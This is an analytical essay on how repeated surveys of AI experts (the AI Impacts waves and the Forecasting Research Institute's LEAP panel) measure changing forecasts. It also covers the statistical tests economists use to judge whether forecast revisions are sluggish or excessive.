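Nearer milestones moved less. Both waves asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel. On average the 50% year came forward by one year, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. If the researchers had cut every wait by a third, a task eight years off would have come forward by nearly three. Among the occupations, AI researchers' own job moved about 22 years earlier and truck driving hardly moved, by the same test that sets aside extreme answers. General enthusiasm after ChatGPT should have brought all the forecasts forward, but some hardly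 changed or moved later. Answers about what would follow machine intelligence also changed little. In all three waves, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of it.

The wider set of venues is the most obvious rival explanation, but it can't have produced most of the shift. Suppose that half of the 2023 respondents came from NeurIPS and ICML, the two original conferences, and still expected machine intelligence in 2060. The other half would have had to expect it around 2034 to bring the whole sample to 2047. The NeurIPS and ICML group's forecast would then have been about 13 years later than the whole sample's. Grace and colleagues looked at this group separately and found that, where they checked, its opinions were very similar to everyone's, which is hard to reconcile with a 13-year gap.

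The two conferences' authors also change from year to year, which a check on venues can't detect. Other figures from 2023 limit how much this could matter. Researchers who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia expected machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. Even if the sample had gone from including none of these researchers to including only them, the date would have moved by 11 years, less than it actually did. Time in the field and citation counts had no significant relation to the forecasts, so an influx of junior researchers wouldn't explain the shift either.

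To see how non-respondents differed from respondents, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 589 non-respondents and 369 respondents. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, women 66%, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69%. Most of these characteristics had little to do with respondents' forecasts. The comparison covers only 2023, so it can't show whether the pattern of non-response had changed since 2022.

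Panel conditioning should be a minor problem when most people are answering for the first time, though not entirely absent, because the invitations link to earlier surveys. A change in how people understood the question is harder to rule out. After a year of using chatbots, respondents may have read "every task" and thought of the kinds of things people type into a chatbot, and none of the checks would detect that. Still, most of the movement in the answers probably reflects a real change in what the field expected.

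### How much the analysis moves the year

The analysts fit a curve to each respondent's answers, but respondents don't see it. Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data to find out how much the result depends on the analysts' choices.

He first examined the shape of the curve. Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters and so generally can't pass through three points. In one of his examples, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. But when he switched to curves that match all three points exactly, the aggregate forecast hardly changed. The bad fits mostly distort the ends of people's forecasts, and these errors seem to average out over a large sample.

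The method of combining the curves matters more. Suppose five experts give chances of 1, 5, 10, 60 and 95% for some early year, and 5, 40, 90, 98 and 100% for a later one. The average rises from 34 to 67%, while the median rises from 10 to 90%. Taking the median therefore makes the group look much surer about when the change will come. With the average, a minority of skeptics can keep the curve low for centuries. For automation of labor, the averaged curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski came to prefer the median, but with very low confidence that it is an improvement. The choice makes little difference to the 50% year, because the two curves cross near the middle.

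His decision to treat tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question does move the 50% year. Pooling the answers with equal weight, he gets 2073, compared with the published 2047 and 2116. He argues that readers will remember a single number whatever the analysts do, and that they have been picking the early one. He looked at 20 articles citing the survey, and seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the earlier date, for machine intelligence, and one gave both.

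One could object that if people understood the two questions differently, the pooled date of 2073 isn't an answer to either. Adamczewski replies that the original analysis already pools answers that depend heavily on framing. In 2023, respondents who named years gave machine intelligence an even chance of arriving within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for set years put the even chance at 34 years, and nobody publishes those figures as separate headlines. That seems a fair defense of a pooled headline, but separate series are more useful for tracking change, since a pooled one would hide a case where expectations about tasks moved and expectations about occupations didn't.

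Pooling moves the 2023 date by 26 years, twice as much as the change between 2022 and 2023. This doesn't make the change an artifact, because the analysts processed both waves the same way and the date moved earlier for both questions. But comparing figures from different analyses can mislead. For example, the published 2060 for 2022 and Adamczewski's 2073 for 2023 would together suggest that researchers had come to expect human-level AI 13 years later, when they had come to expect it sooner.

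The shaded band that Grace and colleagues draw around the aggregate curve is also easy to misread. It shows how precisely the survey estimates the average, not how closely the experts agree, and it is narrower for 2023 than for 2022 because more people answered. The experts still disagreed widely. In the pooled data, the middle half of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1 to 60%.

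### Changed minds and changed people

The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, so a panel recruited in 2016 would probably have missed about half of that year's respondents. A survey of what AI researchers think now should include newcomers with different views. Their arrival is a problem only when measuring whether people changed their minds, because it can shift the results even if nobody did, which is called a composition effect.

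A repeated cross-section provides almost no evidence on that question. Suppose four researchers in 2022 expected machine intelligence in 2040, 2050, 2070 and 2080, an average of 2060. A year later the answers are 2027, 2037, 2057 and 2067, an average of 2047. Everyone may have moved their forecast 13 years earlier. Or the two who said 2040 and 2050 may now say 2057 and 2067, which is 17 years later, while the two who said 2070 and 2080 now say 2027 and 2037, which is 43 years earlier. Both explanations produce the same two sets of answers, so distinguishing them requires matching each panelist's answers across the two surveys.

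*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says repeated surveys capture how experts update after events such as the release of GPT-3. This series gives that idea little support. GPT-3 came out in 2020, between two waves in which the 50% year for machine intelligence stayed almost the same. Researchers may not have changed their forecasts, they may have moved them earlier and then back again, or the later sample may have included different people with different views. The waves were six years apart, so they can't show which of these happened. The drop in 2023 is easier to date but hard to attribute to any one event, because ChatGPT, GPT-4, two widely publicized open letters about AI risk and a burst of government activity all fell in or near the same fourteen months.

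Two analyses published in 2022, one by Zhang and colleagues and one by Stein-Perlman and Grace, followed some of the people who had answered in 2016. Both came out before the 2023 survey, so they cover a period when researchers' forecast date for machine intelligence barely moved. They can't show who changed their mind when that date later shifted.

Inviting the 2022 respondents again in 2023 would have produced few comparable answers. If 15% of the 738 had replied, about 110 people would have answered both surveys. Around 62% of respondents in each wave got the machine-intelligence question, so with independent random assignment only about 42 of the 110 would have answered it twice. Half of those would have switched between naming years and giving probabilities, which changes answers by more than the shift between the two surveys, so only about 21 people's answers would have been comparable.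 Past respondents might well reply more often than strangers, but giving each of them the same questions in the same form as before would help more.

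## Panels that return to the same people: the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A survey of strangers is hard to turn into a panel later, so the Forecasting Research Institute designed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, as a panel from the start. The institute recruits people to take part for years, pays them for each survey and expects them to answer nearly every question. Murphy and colleagues, who run LEAP, plan a survey about once a month until at least late 2028. Waves 8, 9 and 10 kept to that pace, opening on April 20, May 19 and June 16, 2026.

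Each survey has five or six forecasting questions, usually on one theme, so most of the questions in any month are new. Wave 4, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, covered AI research and development. Wave 9, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic backsliding. LEAP surveys the same people every month, but it plans to repeat only the questions its organizers have chosen for repetition, each about once a year.

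### Who is on the panel

AI Impacts surveys people who publish at AI conferences. Murphy and colleagues wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, so they drew up separate lists for four groups.

| Group | Where the organizers looked | People on the list | Completed at least one of the first three surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Highly cited authors, lead authors of top-rated conference papers | 719 | 61 (8.5%) |
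| Economists | Prominent economists, authors on AI and technology | 773 | 66 (8.5%) |
| Industry | Contributors to leading AI models, technical staff at well-funded AI companies | 1,640 | 57 (3.5%) |
| Policy | Research staff at think tanks that work on AI | 881 | 96 (10.9%) |

Others joined in different ways, such as through a colleague's recommendation. The organizers asked invitees to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which makes recommendations less likely to fill the panel with like-minded friends. The organizers sorted the panel's 339 experts by current employer: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics.

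Only 7% of the people on the four lists took part, compared with 15% of those AI Impacts reached in 2023. But LEAP asks people to complete a survey every month for years, while AI Impacts asked for 16 minutes. People who agree to years of monthly surveys are probably unusually interested in forecasting, AI or the money.

The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. Most finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament funded by the US intelligence community. Another 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Many had already taken part in long studies for the Institute, so they are more practiced than typical poll respondents.

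### Separate forecasts, with reasons

For each question, panelists read background information, a recent figure where one exists, and the rules for deciding the outcome. They enter their forecasts and explain them in writing. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters earn half that, and members of the public get $8 per survey.

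Panelists can also win prizes for accuracy. For a yes-or-no event, the organizers use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A lower score is better. Suppose an expert believes an event has a 70% chance. If she reports 0.7, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 0.9, it rises to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

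Percentile forecasts need a different scoring rule. For a 25th percentile, the penalty is 0.75 times the error when the outcome falls below the forecast, and 0.25 times the error when it falls above. An expert whose 25th percentile is 9% gets a penalty of 2.25 if the outcome is 18%, and 3 if it is 5%. Over many questions, she minimizes her total penalty if a quarter of the outcomes fall below her forecasts, as they should for a 25th percentile.

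A panelist therefore has no financial reason to defend an old answer. She also has little financial reason to think hard about a forecast for 2040, because a prize for it is many years away. Murphy and colleagues try to make up for this with prizes for well-argued reasons, which people and AI models judge by secret criteria.

Some questions will have no official statistic to settle them. For these, the organizers plan to ask the panel on the resolution date for its best estimate of the current value, and score the earlier forecasts against that. There may be no better option for something like the loss of human influence over institutions. But if the whole panel has overlooked a change, its estimate will be wrong in the same direction as its forecasts, so the forecasts will still score well.

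Panelists don't discuss their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute had tried discussion in 2022, in a tournament that brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. According to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants had incentives to argue persuasively as well as to forecast accurately. Murphy and colleagues report that debate generally did not resolve the participants' disagreements. They left discussion and teams out of LEAP, and collect one forecast from each person per question in each wave.

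This avoids the convergence of a real-time Delphi, and the organizers still collect the panelists' reasons, which came to 1.7 million words in the first three waves. When a question is repeated, an analyst can check whether a panelist who changed her number also changed her argument. If she did, the new number is better evidence that her judgment changed than if she had kept the old argument.

Panelists all see the same background information, which Murphy and colleagues acknowledge can produce correlated forecasts. For example, panelists forecasting the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist saw a current figure of 2%. The researchers who had produced that figure later revised their estimates to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the organizers repeat the question with the corrected figure, some forecasts may rise simply because the starting point doubled, even if nobody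 expects faster adoption. The organizers could measure this effect by showing the old figure to a random half of the panel and the new one to the other half, then telling everyone the correct figure.

### Weighting the people who joined

The experts who joined differed from those on the original invitation list in two ways that could affect their forecasts. About 28% of respondents had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources where they will do the most good, compared with 14% of invitees. These figures are upper limits because the organizers counted anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or catastrophic risk as having such ties. Only 8% of respondents worked at top AI labs, compared with 18% of invitees.

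To correct for such differences, Murphy and colleagues use raking, a standard polling method that adjusts respondents' weights until the panel resembles the invitation list. To reduce the share with ties to Effective Altruism from 28% to 14%, they would multiply those respondents' weights by 0.5 (14/28) and everyone else's by about 1.19 (86/72). To raise the share of lab employees from 8% to 18%, they would multiply those employees' weights by 2.25 (18/8) and everyone else's by about 0.89 (82/92). Adjusting for employer changes the share with ties to Effective Altruism, so the procedure repeats the adjustments for all the traits until the shares stabilize. The traits also include age, experience, gender, continent and education, and each of the four expert groups gets a quarter of the total weight. After weighting, 12% of the first wave's experts had ties to Effective Altruism and 16% worked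 at top labs.

Murphy and colleagues then checked how far the weights moved the experts' median on each forecast. The table gives these shifts, measured in standard deviations of the experts' answers. Negative numbers mean weighting lowered the median.

| Wave | Largest fall | Middle half of shifts | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.24 | −0.07 to 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 2 | −0.38 | 0 to 0 | 0.19 |
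| 3 | −0.23 | −0.09 to 0 | 0.28 |

The median shift was zero in every wave, and Murphy and colleagues conclude that weighting leaves their main findings unchanged. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that neither imbalance matters. If people with ties to Effective Altruism and lab employees both expect faster progress than other experts, the effects of giving the first group less weight and the second group more would partly cancel out. Forecasters also tend to choose round numbers, so a median of 20% can easily stay at 20% after weighting.

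The extremes in the table matter more for tracking change. If experts' answers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a shift of 0.38 standard deviations is 7.6 points, which could be more than experts actually revise their answers in a year. Changing the weighting method between waves could therefore create a false trend on some questions. Weights also make a panel's figure depend more on a few people. After one pass through the two adjustments above, a lab employee without ties to Effective Altruism would count about six times as much as someone with such ties who doesn't work at a lab. If a few of those lab employees skipped a wave, the average could jump.

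Weighting can only correct for traits the organizers measured. Suppose the lab employees who expect the fastest progress are too busy to join. Giving more weight to their calmer colleagues would match the number of lab employees on the invitation list but not their opinions. As in the AI Impacts surveys, that bias would affect changes less than levels. (A later section covers who has left the panel.)

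### The first question asked twice

Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, included LEAP's first repeated question. The question, originally asked in Wave 1, had panelists forecast AI's net impact on society by the end of 2040. They used six levels of the Technological Richter Scale, a roughly logarithmic scale from Nate Silver's book *On the Edge* that ranks inventions by their impact.

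| Level | Description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month | A leading brand of windshield wipers |
| 6 | Technology of the year | The videocassette recorder |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, automobiles |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel |
| 10 | Epoch-defining event | The rise of humans |

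Panelists divide 100% probability among the levels. Multiplying each level by its probability and adding up the results gives the expected level. For example, an expert who puts 5% on level 6, 45% on level 7, 20% on level 8, 20% on level 9 and 10% on level 10 has an expected level of 7.85. If she then moves 20 percentage points from "decade" to "century", her expected level rises to 8.05.

The average expert moved almost exactly that far. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who completed both waves, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

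| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Since these are matched panelists, newcomers and dropouts can't have caused the rise. Matching matters because different groups can give quite different answers at the same time. In Wave 1, experts were 0.36 levels above superforecasters, nearly twice the experts' own change over nine months. If an organizer had surveyed superforecasters in 2025 and experts in 2026, the average would have risen from 7.50 to 8.06, and more than half of that rise would have come from switching groups.

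The size of the change also depends on the statistic used. The Institute reports that the share of matched experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. That looks much larger than a change of 0.20 on the scale, but a panelist's most likely level can flip when she moves a few percentage points between two nearly equal levels. The average probability that experts gave to level 9 or higher was 32% in Wave 1 and 35% in Wave 8, though these figures include everyone who answered each wave, so changes in membership may have affected them. The expected level uses each person's whole forecast but treats every step on the scale as equal. Because the scale is roughly logarithmic, going from 9 to 10 is a far greater increase in impact than going from 5 to 6.

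### Was the rise more than chance?

The Institute also reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point. The 74% could include people who changed their opinions substantially, since a panelist who moved all her probability from "decade" to "century" would rise by exactly one point. It is more striking that about a quarter of the panel moved by more than a whole level in nine months, and that many of them moved down while the average went up.

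The difference between 15% and 11% could be due to chance. If the percentages refer to the 264 experts and superforecasters, about 40 people raised their forecasts by more than a point and 29 lowered theirs by more than a point. If each of these 69 people had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The difference would therefore be weak evidence of a general rise.

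But it is unclear whether the percentages refer to those 264 people. The Institute gives them right after a sentence that also covers the public, and they are a better fit for a group that includes the public. If individual changes follow a bell curve, with 15% rising by more than one point and 11% falling by more than one point, the average rise is about 0.08. That is close to the public's 0.07 and far below the experts' 0.20 and the superforecasters' 0.39. This is only a hint, since the changes may not follow a bell curve.

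With more than about 625 participants, the difference between 15% and 11% would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. LEAP could reach that number with its public panelists, since *Wave 2* (2025) lists 1,022 of them among its respondents. The difference would then probably be real, but it would mostly reflect the public, and readers would learn little about experts.

Either way, the test leaves out everyone who moved by a point or less, and small changes can add up. Imagine 100 experts, of whom 15 rise by 1.5 points, 11 fall by 1.5 points and 74 rise by 0.2 points. The average increases by about 0.21. The large changes nearly cancel out and contribute only 0.06. The other 0.15 comes from the 74 experts who seemed not to move.

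Whether an average has moved reliably depends on how much individual changes vary. A bell curve fitted to the reported percentages gives those changes a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. At most 60 of the 264 people are superforecasters, so at least 204 are experts. With 204 experts, the standard error of the average change is 0.9 / √204, or about 0.06, and their rise of 0.20 is more than three times that. With 60 superforecasters, the standard error is about 0.12, and their rise of 0.39 is also more than three times as large.

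These estimates are rough, because the experts' changes may vary more than the bell curve suggests and weighting adds some noise. But the experts' rise would remain statistically significant unless the standard deviation reached about 1.45. The average expert and the average superforecaster probably came to expect a larger impact from AI, though any single panelist's change was more likely to reflect inconsistency in her answers than the panel's overall shift.

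Taking part may also have contributed to the rise. A panelist who had completed every survey before Wave 8 had spent about five hours thinking about AI forecasts for the Institute, which could have changed their opinion even if AI had not advanced. The organizers also told panelists that they would never resolve the question, because it is inherently subjective, and offered prizes for the best reasons instead. The comparison therefore shows that panelists rate AI's future impact more highly than before, but it doesn't show that the new rating is more accurate.

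New information can also come out during a wave. Wave 8 asked about the longest software tasks that an AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, as measured by the research organization METR. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, three days before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Panelists who answered in the final days had access to this result, while those who answered in April did not. On fast-moving questions, analysts should compare answers by the day panelists gave them. A slower topic, such as AI's share of work hours, is less likely to change much in three weeks.

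### What yearly repetition could add

If LEAP runs for three years and repeats a question annually, it will collect up to four sets of answers to that question, which gives up to three revisions. This is enough to distinguish a steady climb from a single jump, but not to say much about a change that takes a decade. Many of the forecasts also concern 2030 or 2040, well after the period the organizers have committed to.

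Researchers could learn more from each revised forecast by repeating questions like those in Wave 10, which ran from June 16 to July 7, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results but does not compare them with earlier answers. Panelists made separate forecasts for worlds with different rates of AI progress up to 2030. The median expert expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years if progress was slow and 95 if it was rapid.

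Such forecasts can show why an expectation changed. In a simplified version with only two scenarios,

expected life span = P(slow) × forecast if slow + P(rapid) × forecast if rapid.

An expert who forecasts a life expectancy of 85 years without rapid AI progress and 95 with it, and who gives rapid progress a 25% chance, expects 0.75 × 85 + 0.25 × 95, or 87.5 years. Suppose a year later she expects 89. She may have changed her mind about AI, raising the chance of rapid progress to 40% and keeping both forecasts the same. Or she may have changed her mind about medicine, still giving rapid progress a 25% chance but now thinking it would extend life expectancy to 101 years. Either change would produce the same overall forecast. The same approach would work for AI-assisted work hours, where an expert might revise her view of the technology or of how readily employers adopt it.

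### Other series that return to the same forecasters

Besides LEAP, Murphy and colleagues found only one group of AI experts that researchers had surveyed repeatedly: the 2016 AI Impacts respondents, in the two follow-up analyses published in 2022. Other forecasters return to the same AI questions, but not as members of a survey panel.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) revise their own forecasts as evidence comes in. One of their milestones is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, they reported that their timelines had shortened slightly. They had also added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up engineers' work, because they distrusted their earlier reliance on METR's task lengths.

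Although three people can't represent the field, they can explain each revision in more detail than a 44-minute survey allows. If they change their method, the forecast could move even if nothing had happened in the world. They could isolate that effect by also running the old method on the new evidence and publishing both results. A survey panelist can't do the same with her own judgment, because she can't return to how she thought a year ago.

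The Forecasting Research Institute has also started asking AI models the same questions. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which several leading models search for evidence, estimate the probability of catastrophic events and give short reasons. The Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that the models do this every week, and that the best models now approach superforecasters' accuracy on its forecasting benchmark.

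Weekly repetition would exhaust human experts but not AI models. However, a series based on leading models will have to replace its members as better ones appear, and each replacement can produce a composition effect. While the old models remain available, the organizers can measure this effect directly by having the old and new models answer the same questions in the same week. They can then subtract the difference from the trend.

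## Statistical theory: how an informative revision should behave

A panel that repeats a question produces a series of revisions as well as a latest figure. If experts make full use of what they know, those revisions should have certain statistical properties. Economists have tested professional forecasts for these properties since the 1980s, and the same tests can help show whether a panel's latest figure still lags behind the evidence.

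### Why revisions should be unpredictable

Suppose an expert forecasts the share of US work hours that AI will assist in 2030. Call that share X, her forecast in wave t F(t), and everything she knows at the time I(t). If she reports the average outcome she expects, then

F(t) = E[X | I(t)]

E[F(t+1) | I(t)] = E[ E[X | I(t+1)] | I(t) ] = E[X | I(t)] = F(t).

The second line means that her best guess of her next forecast is her current forecast, provided she forgets nothing in between, so the expected revision is zero. For example, an expert who is sure she will say 25% next year has no good reason to say 18% now. Mathematicians call a series whose expected next change is always zero a martingale. Nordhaus and Durlauf show in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* that a rational forecaster's successive adjustments should fluctuate at random.

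A forecaster may still expect to revise a lot. Suppose a new office assistant has an even chance of being widely adopted next year. If it is, she will forecast 26%, and if it isn't, 10%. Her forecast today should be 18%, the average of the two. She knows she will revise it by eight points, but not in which direction.

The property holds for means but can fail for the medians that most AI panelists report. An expert who sees a 60% chance that the share will be 10% and a 40% chance that it will be 50% has a median of 10% and a mean of 26%. If she finds out the answer before the next wave, her median will stay at 10% or jump to 50%, so its expected change is +16 points. Analysts who test lopsided forecasts should therefore first estimate each expert's mean from her percentiles.

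Revisions that average zero can still go in the same direction several times in a row. If each of three yearly revisions is equally likely to go up or down, all three will go the same way a quarter of the time. Asking more experts does little to reduce that chance, because they all see the same three years of news.

### What a steady drift implies

When revisions keep going the same way more often than chance allows, the likeliest explanation is that news from one wave is still working its way into the forecasts in the next. A simple model has the panel's mean move only part of the way to the level that the evidence supports, E(t):

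F(t) = λ F(t−1) + (1 − λ) E(t).

Here λ is the panel's rigidity, the weight that the old forecast keeps. Suppose new evidence supports 30% instead of 18%, and λ is 0.5. The panel's next three forecasts will be 24, 27 and 28.5%. Someone who reads only the latest figure will underestimate what the evidence supports in every one of those waves. On average, the distance still to go is

λ / (1 − λ) × latest revision,

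which in this case equals the latest revision itself. So after a rise from 18 to 24%, the best estimate is 30%. The correction is only as good as the value of λ, which analysts have to estimate from past behavior. (Why people are slow to revise is a matter for experiments, which a later section covers.)

### Does one revision predict the next?

The most direct test regresses each revision on the one before it:

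revision(t) = a + λ × revision(t−1) + error.

If the panel uses its information fully, λ is zero. If λ is 0.4 and the panel has just raised its forecast by three points, one should expect it to add another 1.2 points in the next wave and two points in total over all later waves. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) applied this idea to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of its 51 tests.

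Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014) found the same thing in a much larger study, *Information Rigidities*. They collected 188,639 individual forecasts of economic growth in 36 countries and measured revisions over three months. For the average forecast, λ was about 0.5. When they allowed λ to vary with the distance to the target year, its baseline was 0.40 for average forecasts and 0.20 for individual ones.

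Dovern and colleagues used individual forecasters' answers and found that 80 to 90% had changed their number at least once in the previous three months. A rigidity of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half the forecasters fail to update in any given quarter. Most of them were paying attention, so the slowness must come mainly from how far they moved or from what averaging does to their answers. For an AI panel, this means that the share of experts who changed their answer is a poor measure of how quickly the panel absorbs news.

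Random noise pushes the correlation between successive revisions the other way. If an expert's opinion never changes but the number she types varies by chance, an unusually high answer will produce a rise and then a fall, and the correlation will be −0.5. Averaging over many experts removes most of this noise, which is one reason to expect higher correlations for a panel's mean than for its members.

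### Does a revision predict the error?

Once outcomes are known, analysts can check directly whether forecasts stopped short. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2015, use the regression

outcome − F(t) = c + β × [F(t) − F(t−1)] + error,

where F is the consensus forecast. A positive β means that after the consensus rises, the outcome tends to be higher still. In the model above, β equals λ / (1 − λ), the same factor as in the correction for lag.

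For US inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, the estimated β is 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. Ignoring the constant, this means that if the consensus rises from 3% to 3.5%, inflation will average about 4.1%. The implied rigidity is 1.23 / 2.23, or 0.55. This would mean that forecasters take in new information every six or seven months, or take it in continuously but give it less than half the weight they would if they could see the economy clearly.

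The estimate is imprecise, even with four decades of quarterly surveys. The 95% confidence interval for β runs from about 0.25 to 2.21, which implies rigidity between 0.20 and 0.69.

A forecaster who has absorbed the news may also revise too little because clients dislike forecasts that keep changing. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that this behavior would produce the same regression result. They doubt that it explains their findings, because they found similar results for academics, consumers and the inflation expectations implied by financial markets. This is a good argument, since consumers have no forecasting reputation to protect.

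Their results on large shocks matter more for slow change. Rigidity fell after a few quarters of recession, and forecasts made shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001 showed no important rigidity. Rigidity rose steadily during the calm decades after the mid-1980s. Forecasters seem to absorb news faster after dramatic events than in calm periods. A gradual loss of human influence would involve few dramatic events, so a panel's estimates could lag most on the questions for which organizers most need them.

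Correcting for lag improves accuracy modestly in practice. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite a calculation by Crowe that adjusting consensus forecasts for their latest revision would have cut the mean squared error by about 5% between 2007 and 2009. Analysts can't estimate β for a 2040 question until 2040. They could estimate it on questions that resolve within a year or two, but rigidity differed between economic variables, and it may differ just as much between next year's benchmark scores and the long-run role of human labor.

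### Does the movement match what was learned?

The third test compares how much a forecast has moved with how much uncertainty has gone. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure the movement of a probability p as the sum of its squared changes, and its uncertainty as p(1 − p). For a single change from p to q,

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

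The left side is movement minus the fall in uncertainty. Since the expected value of q is p, the right side averages zero. On average, a rational forecaster's movement must therefore equal her fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of news she receives.

This determines how much total movement to expect from any forecast. An event with a 20% chance has an uncertainty of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, and none once the outcome is known, so the expected total movement until then is 0.16. Each ten-point change adds 0.1², or 0.01. An expert who alternates between 20% and 30% every month will therefore reach 0.16 after 16 months while being no more certain than at the start.

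One such record proves little, because 0.16 is an average and a rational forecaster can exceed it by chance. Under Augenblick and Rabin's general bound, a single forecast that started at 20% would need a total movement of about 2.2 before one could reject rational updating at the 5% level. That would take about 220 ten-point swings, or 18 years of monthly swings. Augenblick and Rabin therefore pool many forecasts and recommend a total movement of at least 3.

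Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The participants' forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. The excess looks like a personal trait, because among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, a person's excess in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with their excess in the second half. Careless answers also add movement, but they would explain the whole 20% only if forecasts near 50% were randomly off by about 13 percentage points, which Augenblick and Rabin find implausible. The organizers also encouraged people to update, which may have led to some revisions that no news justified.

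The test is poorly suited to finding a slow drift, however. Suppose a panel raises a probability from 20 to 40% in ten steps of two points. The movement is only 0.004, but uncertainty has risen from 0.16 to 0.24, so the panel appears to have moved too much. If it instead lowers the probability from 20 to 10% in one-point steps, it appears to have moved too little. The same sluggishness could cause both results. Augenblick and Rabin's simulations include forecasters who start at 60% when they should be at 50% and then update correctly, so their forecasts drift down on average. With 100 forecasts, the movement test detected the problem 6% of the time, and a simple test of whether the average change was zero detected it 52% of the time.

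When an expert forecasts a quantity, the variance of her forecast should equal the expected sum of her squared revisions until the answer is known. The typical panelist's middle 50% range for AI-assisted work hours in 2030 is 9 to 28%, which on a bell curve corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14 points and a variance of about 200. If that variance fell evenly over five years, it would drop by about 40 a year, so her typical yearly revision should be around six points. Experts who revise by one point a year have ranges that are too wide, are ignoring news, or expect most of the relevant information to arrive late.

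### How a sluggish average can come from jumpy experts

The geopolitical forecasters revised too much and the economists' consensus revised too little, but a single panel can show both patterns. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) regressed forecast errors on forecast revisions for 22 series of economic forecasts, once with the consensus and once with individual answers. The consensus coefficient was positive in 17 series, which indicates underreaction. The individual coefficient was negative in 14, which indicates overreaction. For nominal GDP growth, for example, the coefficient was 0.56 for the consensus and −0.22 for individuals.

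A small example shows how averaging does this. Two experts both forecast 18% for a share that will turn out to be 28%. Each then sees a different, unreliable piece of evidence. A's points to 48% and B's to 8%, which average 28%. Suppose the right weight for evidence this unreliable is 0.3, but both experts overreact and give it 0.45.

| | Old forecast | Evidence points to | New forecast | Revision | Outcome minus forecast |
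|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 48 | 31.5 | +13.5 | −3.5 |
| B | 18 | 8 | 13.5 | −4.5 | +14.5 |
| Average | 18 | 28 | 22.5 | +4.5 | +5.5 |

A moved up and ended too high, while B moved down and ended too low. Their average rose by 4.5 points, but it should have risen by 10. Each expert was right to discount her own evidence, since it could easily have been wrong. But the errors in A's and B's evidence cancel out, so the two pieces together should get far more weight than either should alone. Neither expert can give them that weight because she hasn't seen the other's evidence.

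This mechanism depends on experts having different information. Bordalo and colleagues show that the consensus adjusts faster when more information is public, which may explain why they found little rigidity in forecasts of long-term interest rates, where everyone sees the same market prices. AI experts read many of the same model announcements and benchmark results, so their average may lag less on those topics. It should lag more on how far managers have stopped checking AI decisions, because that evidence is scattered over thousands of workplaces.

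Economists agree less about how individual forecasters react to new information than about how the consensus does. Bordalo and colleagues themselves found underreaction in individual forecasts of unemployment and short-term interest rates. In a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Jeff Fuhrer examined individual answers to three surveys, including the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, and concluded that people significantly underreact to new information. The positive correlations that Dovern and colleagues found for individuals also suggest underreaction. Random noise in the answers can also look like overreaction, because a forecast that is too high by chance raises the revision and lowers the error. Bordalo and colleagues tried to rule this out by relating revisions for one quarter to errors for another, and still found overreaction.

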